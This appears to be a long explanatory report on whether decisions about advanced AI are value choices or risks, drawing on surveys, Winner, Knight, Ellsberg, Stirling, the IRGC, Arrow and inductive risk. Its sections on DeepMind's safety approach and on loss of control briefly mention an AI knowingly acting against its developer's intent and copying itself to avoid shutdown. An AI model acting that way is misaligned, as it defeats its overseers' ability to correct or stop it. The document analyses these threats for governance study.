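# Treating decisions about advanced AI as value choices rather than as risks to manage

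## What makes a decision about AI a value choice rather than a risk?

Governments and companies that set rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly treat it as a source of risk. They ask how likely a harm is, how severe it would be and what would reduce it. Critics, several of them political theorists or scholars of technology and society, object that this approach skips questions that come first, such as what AI is for, who gains from it, and which tasks and decisions people should keep for themselves. They argue that the public should answer these questions because safety engineering cannot.

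### One decision, two framings

One example is the decision whether to build AI that exceeds people at most work. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, is already planning for such AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), including systems that perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

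They approach such systems as a problem of preventing severe harm, which can arise in four ways. In misuse, a user deliberately turns the system to harmful ends. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, while in mistakes it does damage without knowing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. They propose to counter misuse and misalignment with tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on access, better training, and monitoring in case the training fails. They leave structural risks out of scope, partly because these often call for new norms or institutions that developers are badly placed to create. On this approach, the decision depends on how likely misuse or loss of control is, and how far developers can reduce that likelihood.

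Even if developers made advanced AI systems safe, people could still ask whether they want them. Someone would own the systems and collect the income from work that others used to do. Parents might prefer human teachers, and citizens might prefer human judges, for reasons unrelated to error rates. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a March 2026 open letter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It presents a choice between replacing people in ever more roles and building AI that strengthens what people can do. The letter associates the first option with unaccountable power and the second with dignity and liberty, which shows that a question about values can be worded to favor one answer, just as a question about risk can.

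Campaigners often present a decision about AI as both a risk and a value choice. On 22 October 2025, scientists and other public figures called for a halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures. Prince Harry, who also signed, said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", which is a statement about what AI should be for. The buy-in condition could concern either risk or values, since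 the public might withhold consent because it doubts the safety evidence or because it does not want superintelligence at all.

In the strict sense, a *risk* is a possible harm for which someone can state both the outcomes and their probabilities with reasonable confidence. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but does not require anyone to know that probability. Shah and colleagues use the word even more loosely, for harms that they must prepare against before clear evidence exists. The more exact words are *uncertainty* where the probabilities have no sound basis, *ambiguity* where people disagree about which outcomes matter, and *ignorance* where some outcomes are unknown. A *value choice* is a decision that depends on which ends, rights or ways of life to prefer, and that more facts alone cannot settle. *Risk framing*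 means presenting a decision as a matter of estimating, reducing and accepting harms. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year.

### Does the objection survive if the danger goes?

One rough way to tell a value choice from a risk is to ask whether people would still object if the danger were gone. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried something close to this in 2025. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that they had 2,357 US adults rate samples from a list of 940 occupations twice, first assuming current AI and then assuming AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

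In 12% of occupations, people's objections to AI persisted even when it performed better. These occupations include caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, according to the researchers' abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). On a seven-point scale, people rated the moral repugnance of using AI at 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 2.17 for file clerks. Friis and Riley call objections that fade as AI improves "performance-based" and those that persist "principle-based". They conclude that resistance in most occupations is performance-based.

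That finding counts against the view that the public mainly has objections of principle, but Friis and Riley asked about jobs one at a time. A respondent can accept automated filing, transport planning and biostatistics and still reject an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. Deciding whether to build general AI is closer to deciding whether to accept that kind of economy.

The test also doesn't always give a clear result. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Of the respondents, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, took this as a sign of distrust in AI. If he is right, many respondents did not believe the premise, and their worry was still about performance. But the percentages would also fit if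 some respondents thought that a person ought to answer for a diagnosis.

The same difficulty affects the most direct evidence on superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, in which 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives corresponding figures of 17% and 40% for "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals. People who would wait for proof of safety are treating the decision as a risk, but those who answer "never" may either reject the goal or believe that the proof will never come. Some of the reasons respondents had to weigh do concern ends. For example, 65% considered the replacement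 of human decision-making a good reason not to build superhuman AI, almost the same share as for human extinction (66%).

The definition of a value choice also faces a philosophical challenge, because some researchers think more facts might settle such questions. Russell has proposed machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines start out uncertain about those preferences and learn them from human behaviour. On that view, a question about values becomes a very hard estimation problem.

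Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, reply by distinguishing two situations. In "normative uncertainty", an answer exists but the machine hasn't learned it yet. In "normative indeterminacy", the people concerned have no prior standard or consensus for it to learn. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of options "on a par", which differ in kind and matter about equally, with neither better than the other. Human courts and automated courts that rule faster and more consistently might be such a pair. Dobbe and colleagues want the affected parties to deliberate over such choices, because those parties differ in interests and power. They also point out that AI systems change the practices and values of the people who live with them. This seems the more serious problem for Russell's proposal when the system would do most work, because the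 preferences it learned beforehand might change once it arrived.

### Winner's argument about the word "risk"

In his 1986 book *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people who agree to discuss a technology as a "risk" have already conceded something. In the second edition, the chapter is titled "Risk Assessment: A Hazardous Pursuit".

Winner distinguishes a risk from a hazard. If a deep pit lies beside the path that children take to school, reasonable people agree, without estimating anything first, that someone should fill it or fence it. Once people call a danger a risk, they have to measure it, compare it with other dangers and judge whether it is worth bearing. Winner traces this to ordinary usage. People try to remove hazards, but they sometimes choose to take risks in the hope of gain, as investors and gamblers do. Critics who call a technology's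 dangers risks therefore accept that they must judge the technology in light of some good it brings, and that they themselves receive part of that good. They might have wanted to contest both assumptions.

Once a problem is treated as a risk, scientific standards of proof also begin to govern the decision to act. Winner's example is Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State. The geneticist Dante Picciano reported that residents there faced a higher risk of cancer, miscarriage and birth defects, but urged prudence in interpreting the results because the study lacked a contemporary control group. Prudence here meant waiting for better research while the chemicals stayed where they were. Winner thinks that when the cost of every remedy is weighed as well, the discussion will usually favour existing industrial practice, whatever the participants intend.

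The word "risk" does not always imply a possible benefit. People speak of the risk of frostbite with no gain in mind, and the EU's legal definition of risk doesn't mention benefits. But people do weigh benefits against harms when they decide how much risk to accept. Shah and colleagues assume that AGI, like any transformative technology, will bring significant benefits as well as significant risks. A reader who doubts the benefits, or expects them to go to other people, has to object before the analysis of harms begins.

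Winner's claim that risk talk protects the status quo also doesn't fully fit AI. The signatories of the superintelligence statement use the language of risk to demand a prohibition and place the burden of proof on developers. How risk talk affects a decision seems to depend a good deal on who has to prove what.

Winner accepted the word "risk" for early research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists combined genetic material from different sources. A dangerous organism might have escaped from the laboratory, and nobody knew how likely that was. (In the strict terms above, this was uncertainty.) But Winner thought the word would badly misdescribe a decision to take control of human evolution, and he feared a future rule that would allow any new genetic configuration unless someone could show a substantial, quantifiable risk. The distinction carries over to AI fairly well. Loss of control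 over a powerful system resembles the organism's escape, while handing most human work to machines looks more like the decision about evolution.

Winner's following chapter, however, is just as critical of the word "values". Winner complains that people use it for motives, consumer preferences, social norms and moral principles, and that it makes all of these sound like private tastes that nobody can argue about. Winner suggests naming the specific thing instead. For AI, that would mean asking who owns the systems, who loses a livelihood and who may overrule a machine, rather than whether AI reflects "human values".

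### Three claims in one thesis

The critics' thesis contains three claims that writers often treat as one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical methods, makes all three. The first is the *conceptual* claim that decisions about risk contain value judgements. The proposed method needs a number, δ, for the failure rate that society will accept in a given use, and no study of the system's behaviour or training data can supply it. The second is the *empirical* claim that system designers typically make such judgements without stating them. The third is the *normative* claim that legitimate public deliberation should set δ before certification begins.

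Analysis alone can establish that measuring a risk does not settle whether it is acceptable. If testing shows that a system fails once in 10,000 uses, someone still has to decide whether that rate is tolerable. But the same is true of bridges and medicines, so this point alone does not show that risk assessment is the wrong tool for AI.

The empirical claim needs evidence about documents, meetings and decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' policies for handling severe risks. One framework earned 50% for defining its risk thresholds but zero for the process behind its risk tolerance, because the assessors found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what level of risk it would accept. This gap does not show that risk framing was the cause, since a company in a hurry might have skipped public consultation under any framing. *The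 Stories We Govern By* (2025) draws on research into "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of a technological future that scholars study to identify the unstated reasons behind policy. Such studies can uncover unstated values, but showing that a different vocabulary would have led to a different policy is harder and requires comparing cases.

The normative claim rests on moral and political argument. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives reasonable disagreement as one motive for it. People differ over which reasons bear on a decision and how much each should count, and ethical theories differ too. A developer who builds in one answer therefore owes a justification to everyone who holds another. Justifying democracy takes a further argument, because a majority can impose its answer on a minority much as a developer can, and courts or individual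 choice might handle some disagreements better.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A regulator that published its accepted failure rate, gave its reasons and invited objections would be making a value judgement openly, so the conceptual claim would be true and the empirical one false. Or suppose that companies do hide their judgements. The right remedy might still be compulsory disclosure, or a legal right that no majority can take away, and then the normative claim would be false even though the other two were true. The public may not fully share the normative claim either. In a Future of Life Institute poll on who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and government agencies a close second.

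"Democratically" can also refer to several procedures. An elected parliament can bargain, amend and return to a question later. A referendum reaches every voter but usually offers a fixed choice, and the result can depend heavily on the options. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 63% preferred banning the most advanced AI to leaving it unregulated, but 21% supported a ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. A mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to study an issue and make recommendations, has time to question the options, but voters don't elect its members.

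Real procedures can combine these forms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts how Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, dealt with recombinant DNA research. In 1976 a review board of scientists, physicians, officials and other citizens began meeting in public twice a week to hear researchers and debate safety rules. The research was threatened with a complete ban if the board could not agree on terms acceptable to the city council. The elected council passed an ordinance in February 1977. Residents had secured a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal guidelines. Much of the argument was about containment, which Winner was content to call a risk, so a city can decide democratically and still use the language of risk. The research went ahead on the city's terms, and Cambridge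 became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

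## How do risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance differ?

When the Cambridge review board met in 1976, economists had been arguing for half a century about whether dangers with unknown odds need different treatment from dangers with known odds. Sociologists and risk scholars later extended the argument to cases where people dispute the possible outcomes or cannot list them.

### Odds that nobody knows

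In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. He wrote that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". Knight used the distinction to explain profit, which he saw as the reward for acting on guesses about things nobody can measure, such as whether a new product will sell. By contrast, a champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* summarises the contrast as objective measurement versus subjective estimate.

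The British economist John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921. He treated probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion, and held that the evidence is often too weak to yield a number. In a 1937 article, he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. Dow (2016), in *Uncertainty*, contrasts this with mainstream economics, which treats a missing probability as information that someone could in principle obtain. For Keynes, the probability often does not exist, because economies change their structure and people create things that nobody could have listed beforehand. This matters to a government waiting for better evidence, because more research will help if the odds exist but may never produce a firm number for something that is still changing.

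In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey seven rules of consistency behaves as if they gave every event a definite probability and then picked the option with the highest *expected utility*. An option's expected utility is the average value to that person of its outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. On this view, we can infer a person's probabilities from their choices even when the evidence doesn't provide any.

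Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked for choices in which reasonable people refuse to follow Savage's rules. In the best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the subject chooses first between bets A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
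|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 30 in 90 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 60 in 90 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | 30 to 90 in 90 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 60 in 90 |

Most people preferred A to B, which implies that they think red is likelier than black. They also preferred D to C, which implies that they think "black or yellow" is likelier than "red or yellow". Since yellow is in both pairs, this means they think black is likelier than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices, so an observer cannot infer from them what probability these people assign to black. They seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

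Ellsberg put the problem to leading theorists at seminars and gave them time to reconsider. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's rules. Others broke the rules and stood by their choices, including, by Ellsberg's account, Savage himself.

To explain such choices, Ellsberg proposed that people combine their best estimate of the chance of winning with the lowest chance that the evidence allows. The weight on the estimate, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects their confidence in it. Suppose the best estimate is 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and ρ is 1/4. Bet B scores (1/4 × 1/3) + (3/4 × 0) = 1/12, against 1/3 for A. Bet C scores (1/4 × 2/3) + (3/4 × 1/3) = 5/12, against 2/3 for D. With full confidence (ρ = 1), A and B score the same, as do C and D. A minority of subjects preferred the bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. Two regulators could therefore agree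 on all the evidence about a technology and still differ over how much weight to give the worst case.

Ellsberg called the urn's unknown probabilities "ambiguity", and economists still use the word this way. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that some medical researchers do too. In the strict terms used for governing technology, the urn is a case of uncertainty, because only the probabilities are unknown. Everyone knows the possible colours and agrees that $100 is better than nothing. Risk governance scholars reserve "ambiguity" for disagreement over what outcomes mean and how much they matter, so economists' findings about "ambiguity aversion" aren't evidence about conflicts of values.

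In *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne added another condition, *indeterminacy*, in which a chain of cause and effect stays open because it depends on what people and institutions go on to do. For example, a toxicologist can measure what a pesticide does to a worker in protective clothing, but whether farms supply the clothing and workers wear it in hot weather depends on habits and supervision that the regulator's own decision may change. Wynne also linked ignorance to commitment, arguing that the more a society builds on a body of knowledge, the more it exposes itself to whatever that knowledge leaves out.

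### Stirling's matrix

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, arranges risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance in a grid in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012). The grid separates them by whether people are confident or doubtful about each of the two quantities that risk assessors multiply together, the probability of each outcome and its magnitude. Stirling matches each cell with methods that suit it.

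| | Outcomes clear and agreed | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Firm basis for probabilities | Risk: risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis | Ambiguity: public deliberation, interactive modelling, Q-method, multicriteria mapping |
| No firm basis for probabilities | Uncertainty: interval analysis, scenarios, sensitivity testing, decision rules | Ignorance: monitoring, reversible steps, flexible commitments, diversity of options |

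Under *risk*, analysts can multiply each outcome by its probability, add up the results and compare options. Stirling accepts that this works for road and airline safety, consumer products in normal use and familiar diseases. But analysts also use it where it fits badly. For example, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported tiny margins of error or none, yet the results of equally authoritative studies differed by many orders of magnitude, and someone could use them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

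Under *uncertainty*, analysts can report a range (interval analysis) or change one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds (sensitivity testing). They can also use a decision rule that needs no probabilities, such as "minimax regret", which favours the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice, across all the futures considered, is smallest. Stirling presents the Bank of England's interest rate committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons, as a model for this kind of expert advice.

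*Ambiguity* can persist after an outcome has happened, when probability is no longer in question. An article by Stirling on Truthout gives the example of the Iraq War, which was certainly taking place while people still disagreed about what it meant. Regulators also create ambiguity when they choose which question to ask. "Is this safe?", "is this the best option?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" can have different answers for the same product. The methods for this cell bring out differences of view. In Q-method, for instance, participants rank statements, and researchers look for groups of people who rank them alike. In multicriteria mapping, participants score options against their own criteria.

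Damage to the ozone layer was a case of *ignorance*. Chemists considered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, to be especially harmless. Nobody had thought that they might damage the ozone layer, so nobody had estimated the probability. Since a calculation cannot include an unimagined harm, Stirling recommends watching for surprises, preferring reversible steps and pursuing several technologies at once. That last precaution is hard to maintain because societies often lock themselves into one technology, as they did with the QWERTY keyboard.

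Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, calls the grid a heuristic and says that the four conditions usually occur together. The grid also has a weakness, because its lower right cell, ignorance, does not separate disputes about known outcomes from unawareness of other outcomes. If farmers and ecologists disagree about what counts as damage, and nobody can give odds, the grid puts the problem under ignorance even though the list of outcomes may be complete. It seems safer to check separately for missing odds, disagreement about what matters and gaps in the list.

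### Who should take part?

The German risk scholars Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn developed a scheme that uses these distinctions to decide who should be consulted. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) adopted a version of it in a 2005 white paper. *Integrated Environmental Health Impact Assessment for Risk Governance Purposes* describes the scheme's principle as matching strategies and participation to the complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity of each problem.

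Agency staff can handle a simple, routine problem themselves. A *complex* problem has many interacting causes, which makes it hard to trace an effect to any one of them, so the staff bring in outside experts to settle the facts. Under *uncertainty*, they add stakeholders, such as industry and the groups directly affected, to help judge how much caution is worth its drawbacks. Under *ambiguity*, they also add the general public.

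The IRGC distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. In *interpretive* ambiguity, people accept a measurement but disagree about what it means. For example, experts might agree that a phone's radiation changes brain activity but disagree about whether that is harmful. In *normative* ambiguity, people agree that something is a harm or a benefit but disagree about whether it is tolerable or fair. More research could settle some interpretive disputes, for instance by showing whether the change in brain activity leads to illness. It is much less likely to settle normative ones, so normative ambiguity is the closest match in this scheme to a value choice.

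The IRGC has no separate class for ignorance, but it differs more from Stirling on routine risks. According to *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation*, every IRGC class except linear, routine risks calls for an assessment that takes account of how people perceive the risk. Stirling wants public engagement even for routine risks, because assessors still have to decide which options to compare, how to weigh different harms and how much protection is enough. But nobody has time to deliberate over every household appliance, and a published standard that people can challenge may be enough for routine cases.

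### Four questions about AI

The error rate of a deployed classifier belongs under risk. A bank that uses AI to flag fraudulent payments, for example, can define both errors, missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer, and it usually learns later which payments were fraudulent. If the system is wrong on 200 of 10,000 payments drawn at random, its estimated error rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points by standard sampling theory. The estimate holds only while new payments resemble the sample, and fraudsters will try to change their methods to avoid detection.

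AI-aided cyberattack belongs mainly under uncertainty. Security specialists can describe the outcomes, such as stolen data, power cuts or a hospital locked out of its records, because attackers have caused all of these before. They can also count past attacks, but those happened when tools were weaker and defences were different. Attackers also change their methods in response to what defenders do, as in Wynne's indeterminacy. Competent forecasters may therefore give very different probabilities, with no track record to check them against.

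Losing control of AI systems more capable than people is harder to classify. Researchers have described particular outcomes, such as a system copying itself to avoid being shut down, and each of these fits under uncertainty. The question as a whole fits better under ignorance, because a system more capable than the people trying to foresee its actions might find means they have not imagined. A sceptic could reply that any new technology might bring surprises, and that a label which fits everything cannot guide a decision. One answer is that some surprises are harder to reverse. Researchers can test a new drug on a few volunteers and stop if something goes wrong, but people who had lost control of a very capable system might not be able to regain it.

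Replacing human work or judgement is mainly a matter of ambiguity. People can agree on what happened after a court automated its rulings and still disagree about whether it was progress. Evidence of better performance would not persuade people whose objections are what Friis and Riley call principle-based. The question also involves uncertainty, because economists have no firm odds for how many jobs will be lost, and ignorance, because nobody can list all the effects on a generation that never learns to do the work.

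A narrower decision can also involve all four conditions. Suppose a hospital wants AI to read scans without a radiologist. The AI's error rate on scans like those in the tests is a matter of risk. Its performance on new scanners is uncertain, and so is whether doctors will lose the skill to catch its mistakes. Patients may disagree about whether they are owed a person who is accountable for the diagnosis, which is ambiguity. The system may also fail in ways that nobody has thought to test, which is ignorance. A low error rate would help the hospital with the risk but would not resolve the other three problems.

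### Can't any belief be a probability?

Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, deny that uncertainty is a separate condition from risk. If someone will pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a certain harm occurs by 2030, their probability for the harm is about 10%. A government that licenses an AI system is making a similar bet, whether or not it states a probability. Stating one lets critics challenge it and everyone check it later. Bayesians also argue that if people's odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Ellsberg replied in his doctoral thesis (1962) that people can hold a range of probabilities, say 5% to 30%, without being open to such a loss.

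Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty but denies that this method can produce one objective value for everyone. Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives nuclear safety as a warning. Regulators had used models to estimate that a given reactor would release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After Chernobyl and three meltdowns at Fukushima, the actual rate was worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years. Counting the Fukushima meltdowns as a single accident, because they had a common cause, would halve that rate, but the models would still be wrong by a factor of more than 100. A Bayesian could fairly answer that the models were bad and that the accidents are the kind of evidence that should correct them. That answer is less reassuring when the first accident might leave no further chance to learn.

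A probability also needs a clear question. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, advises assessors that if they cannot define a question well, they cannot quantify the uncertainty about it. Two experts who put the chance of "losing control of AI" at 1% and 20% may have different events in mind. Agreeing on a definition would help, but it could reveal a dispute about what kind of control people ought to keep.

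Better definitions and forecasts would not resolve the disagreement over values. Suppose every expert gave a 60% chance that AI will do most office work within fifteen years. One person might welcome the free time, while another might dread the loss of independence or of a skilled trade. Savage's method multiplies each probability by a utility that each person supplies, so these two people could agree on the 60% and still assign different utilities to the outcome.

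### What Arrow's theorem can prove

Stirling argues that, under ambiguity, combining everyone's preferences into one social ranking for analysts to work from cannot yield a uniquely correct answer. He calls definitive science-based decisions "a fundamental contradiction in terms". The Nobel-winning work on rational choice that he cites is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951.

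Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule should work whatever rankings people hold. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no one person should dictate the outcome.

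Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three equal groups rank human courts, automated courts and a mixed system.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Mixed | Automated |
| 2 | Mixed | Automated | Human |
| 3 | Automated | Human | Mixed |

Group 3 might dislike the mixed system because it blurs responsibility. Two of the three groups then prefer human courts to mixed ones, two prefer mixed courts to automated ones, and two prefer automated courts to human ones, so whichever system a government picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

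Arrow's theorem supports a weaker conclusion than Stirling's. It rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but particular disputes may still have a clear answer. If the only issue is how strict a rule should be, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, majority voting yields a stable winner. Economists can also avoid Arrow's result by measuring how much people gain or lose as well as how they rank the options, but they then have to decide how one person's gain compares with another's loss, which is a value choice. The theorem applies to parliaments and citizens' assemblies as much as to expert committees, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. It does show that a plural society has to choose a decision rule, because no neutral formula can replace that choice.

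### Who decides which cell a problem belongs in?

Whoever classifies a problem influences which methods are accepted and who takes part in the decision. Stirling argues that simple risk numbers suit people who benefit from the status quo, because the numbers look objective while the assumptions behind them stay hidden. A developer that classifies loss of control as a risk makes it a job for its own engineers. Critics also have an incentive to choose the classification that suits them, since a campaigner who treats every danger of AI as ignorance or a clash of values can dismiss good evidence that a particular system is safe.

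The IRGC's white paper gives the task of classifying a problem to a screening board of risk assessors, managers and key stakeholders, such as industry and campaign groups. The board does this before the formal assessment starts, and others can reclassify the problem as evidence comes in. Reclassifying is useful because research can uncover new uncertainties as well as reduce old ones, as *The social amplification of risk framework* notes. But the general public has no seat on the board. If the board treated the replacement of teachers as a complex problem about exam results, parents with other objections might never get a hearing that could show the classification was wrong.

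Stirling considers the choice among these four categories inherently subjective, but people can check parts of it. If independent teams with the same data reach probabilities that differ a thousandfold, the problem is not one of risk in the strict sense. If affected groups name different harms when asked separately, an agency has reason to look for ambiguity. Ignorance is the hardest to test for because nobody can count the outcomes that nobody has thought of, although past surprises from similar technologies offer some guide.

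## Where do value judgements enter a risk assessment?

Assessing a problem can require value judgements even when the problem is clearly one of risk. Suppose a city is considering an AI system that would answer emergency calls and decide which ones need an ambulance. The assessors have to choose which harms to count, how to measure them and what to compare the system with. They also have to decide how much evidence to require, how to add up effects on different people, and how much harm to accept.

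### What to count, and against what

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk that refers to consequences for "something that humans value". Under that definition, listing the harms requires some view of what people value. Any list for the emergency line would include a missed heart attack, but it might leave out the distress of callers who want to speak to a person, or the loss of the dispatchers' jobs. An omitted harm counts for zero in the final figure, even if nobody argued that it was unimportant.

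The assessors then need a unit of measurement. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Paul Slovic (1999) used American coal mining to show that the choice of unit can change whether a risk appears to rise or fall. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, while deaths per miner rose slightly. The two measures diverged because each miner was producing more coal. If output per miner doubles and deaths per miner rise by 10%, for example, deaths per ton fall by 45%. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal may care more about deaths per ton, and a union may care more about deaths per miner.

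Slovic concludes that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". The coal figures support the narrower claim that the facts don't determine which measure to use. An assessor can publish both measures, but a rule requiring mines to become "safer" has to specify one.

The choice of comparison can also reverse a result. In trials published in 2003, British researchers compared GM crops that tolerate weedkiller with conventional varieties. Wildlife did worse with the GM oilseed rape and beet and better with the GM maize. Some scientists objected that the researchers should have used conventionally bred crops that also tolerate weedkiller. That would have isolated the effect of genetic modification, whereas the trials measured the effect of the farming methods that came with it. In *GM crops: good or bad?*, Mayer and Stirling (2004) regard this as a legitimate debate that science alone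 cannot settle. The city also has to choose a comparison, since its AI system might do better than today's overworked dispatchers but worse than the extra dispatchers it could hire for the same money.

### How much proof is enough?

Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one may be wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel called this chance of error *inductive risk* in 1965. "Risk" is used loosely here, because the chance of error need not have a known probability. Richard Rudner had argued in 1953 that people should demand stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious. For example, they should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

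Suppose a developer must either release a new AI model or delay it, and testers estimate a probability *p* that the model is dangerous. Delaying a safe model causes a loss of C1, mainly in forgone benefits. Releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of C2. The two correct decisions, releasing a safe model and delaying a dangerous one, cause no loss.

| | Model is safe (probability 1 − p) | Model is dangerous (probability p) | Expected cost |
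|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | C1 | 0 | (1 − p) × C1 |
| Release | 0 | C2 | p × C2 |

Delay has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2. Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the developer should delay when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose the testers put *p* at 5%. One adviser thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That adviser has a threshold of 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and so advises delay. Another thinks it would be 9 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 10%, and advises release. If C1 is 1, both put the expected harm of delay at 0.95, but the first puts the expected harm of release at 4.95 and the second at 0.45. They agree on every fact, including what would happen if the model turned out to be dangerous, and differ only over how bad that would be compared with a needless delay.

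The advisers' different thresholds lead to different decisions only when *p* is between 1% and 10%. If better tests lowered the estimate to 0.5%, both would release the model, and at 20% both would delay. More evidence can therefore end a practical dispute without changing anyone's values. But if the testers could say only that *p* is somewhere between 0.5% and 20%, neither adviser could decide just by applying their threshold.

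The rule also contains value judgements. It puts both losses on one scale and treats the lowest average loss as the best result. Someone who believes that a company must not expose other people to a catastrophe without their consent would reject the calculation, whatever the numbers.

### Judgements inside the science

Rudner and Hempel focused on the moment when a scientist accepts or rejects a claim. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the same problem arises earlier, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from experiments on dioxins, toxic industrial by-products that cause cancer in rats.

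Toxicologists compare cancer rates in rats that receive a chemical with those in rats that don't. They attribute a difference to the chemical only if it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives (harmless doses that look harmful) but more false negatives (harmful doses that look harmless). False positives tend to impose needless costs on industry, while false negatives tend to damage public health. Larger experiments would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats.

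In a study with 50 rats at each dose, a chemical that caused cancer in an extra 1% of them would affect half a rat on average, which no test could detect. Some toxicologists treat the lack of a significant effect as evidence of a safe dose, but their experiment may have been too small to detect the harm. Others assume that the danger shrinks steadily with the dose and never reaches zero. Both assumptions were plausible for dioxins, and they led to different regulations. Tests of AI systems have a similar limit. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1% by the usual statistical standard.

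Pathologists disagreed about how to classify the data in a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Regulators relied heavily on the study when they set limits for dioxins. One pathologist re-examined its slides of rat livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each examination gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify all the abnormalities, so they settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 results.

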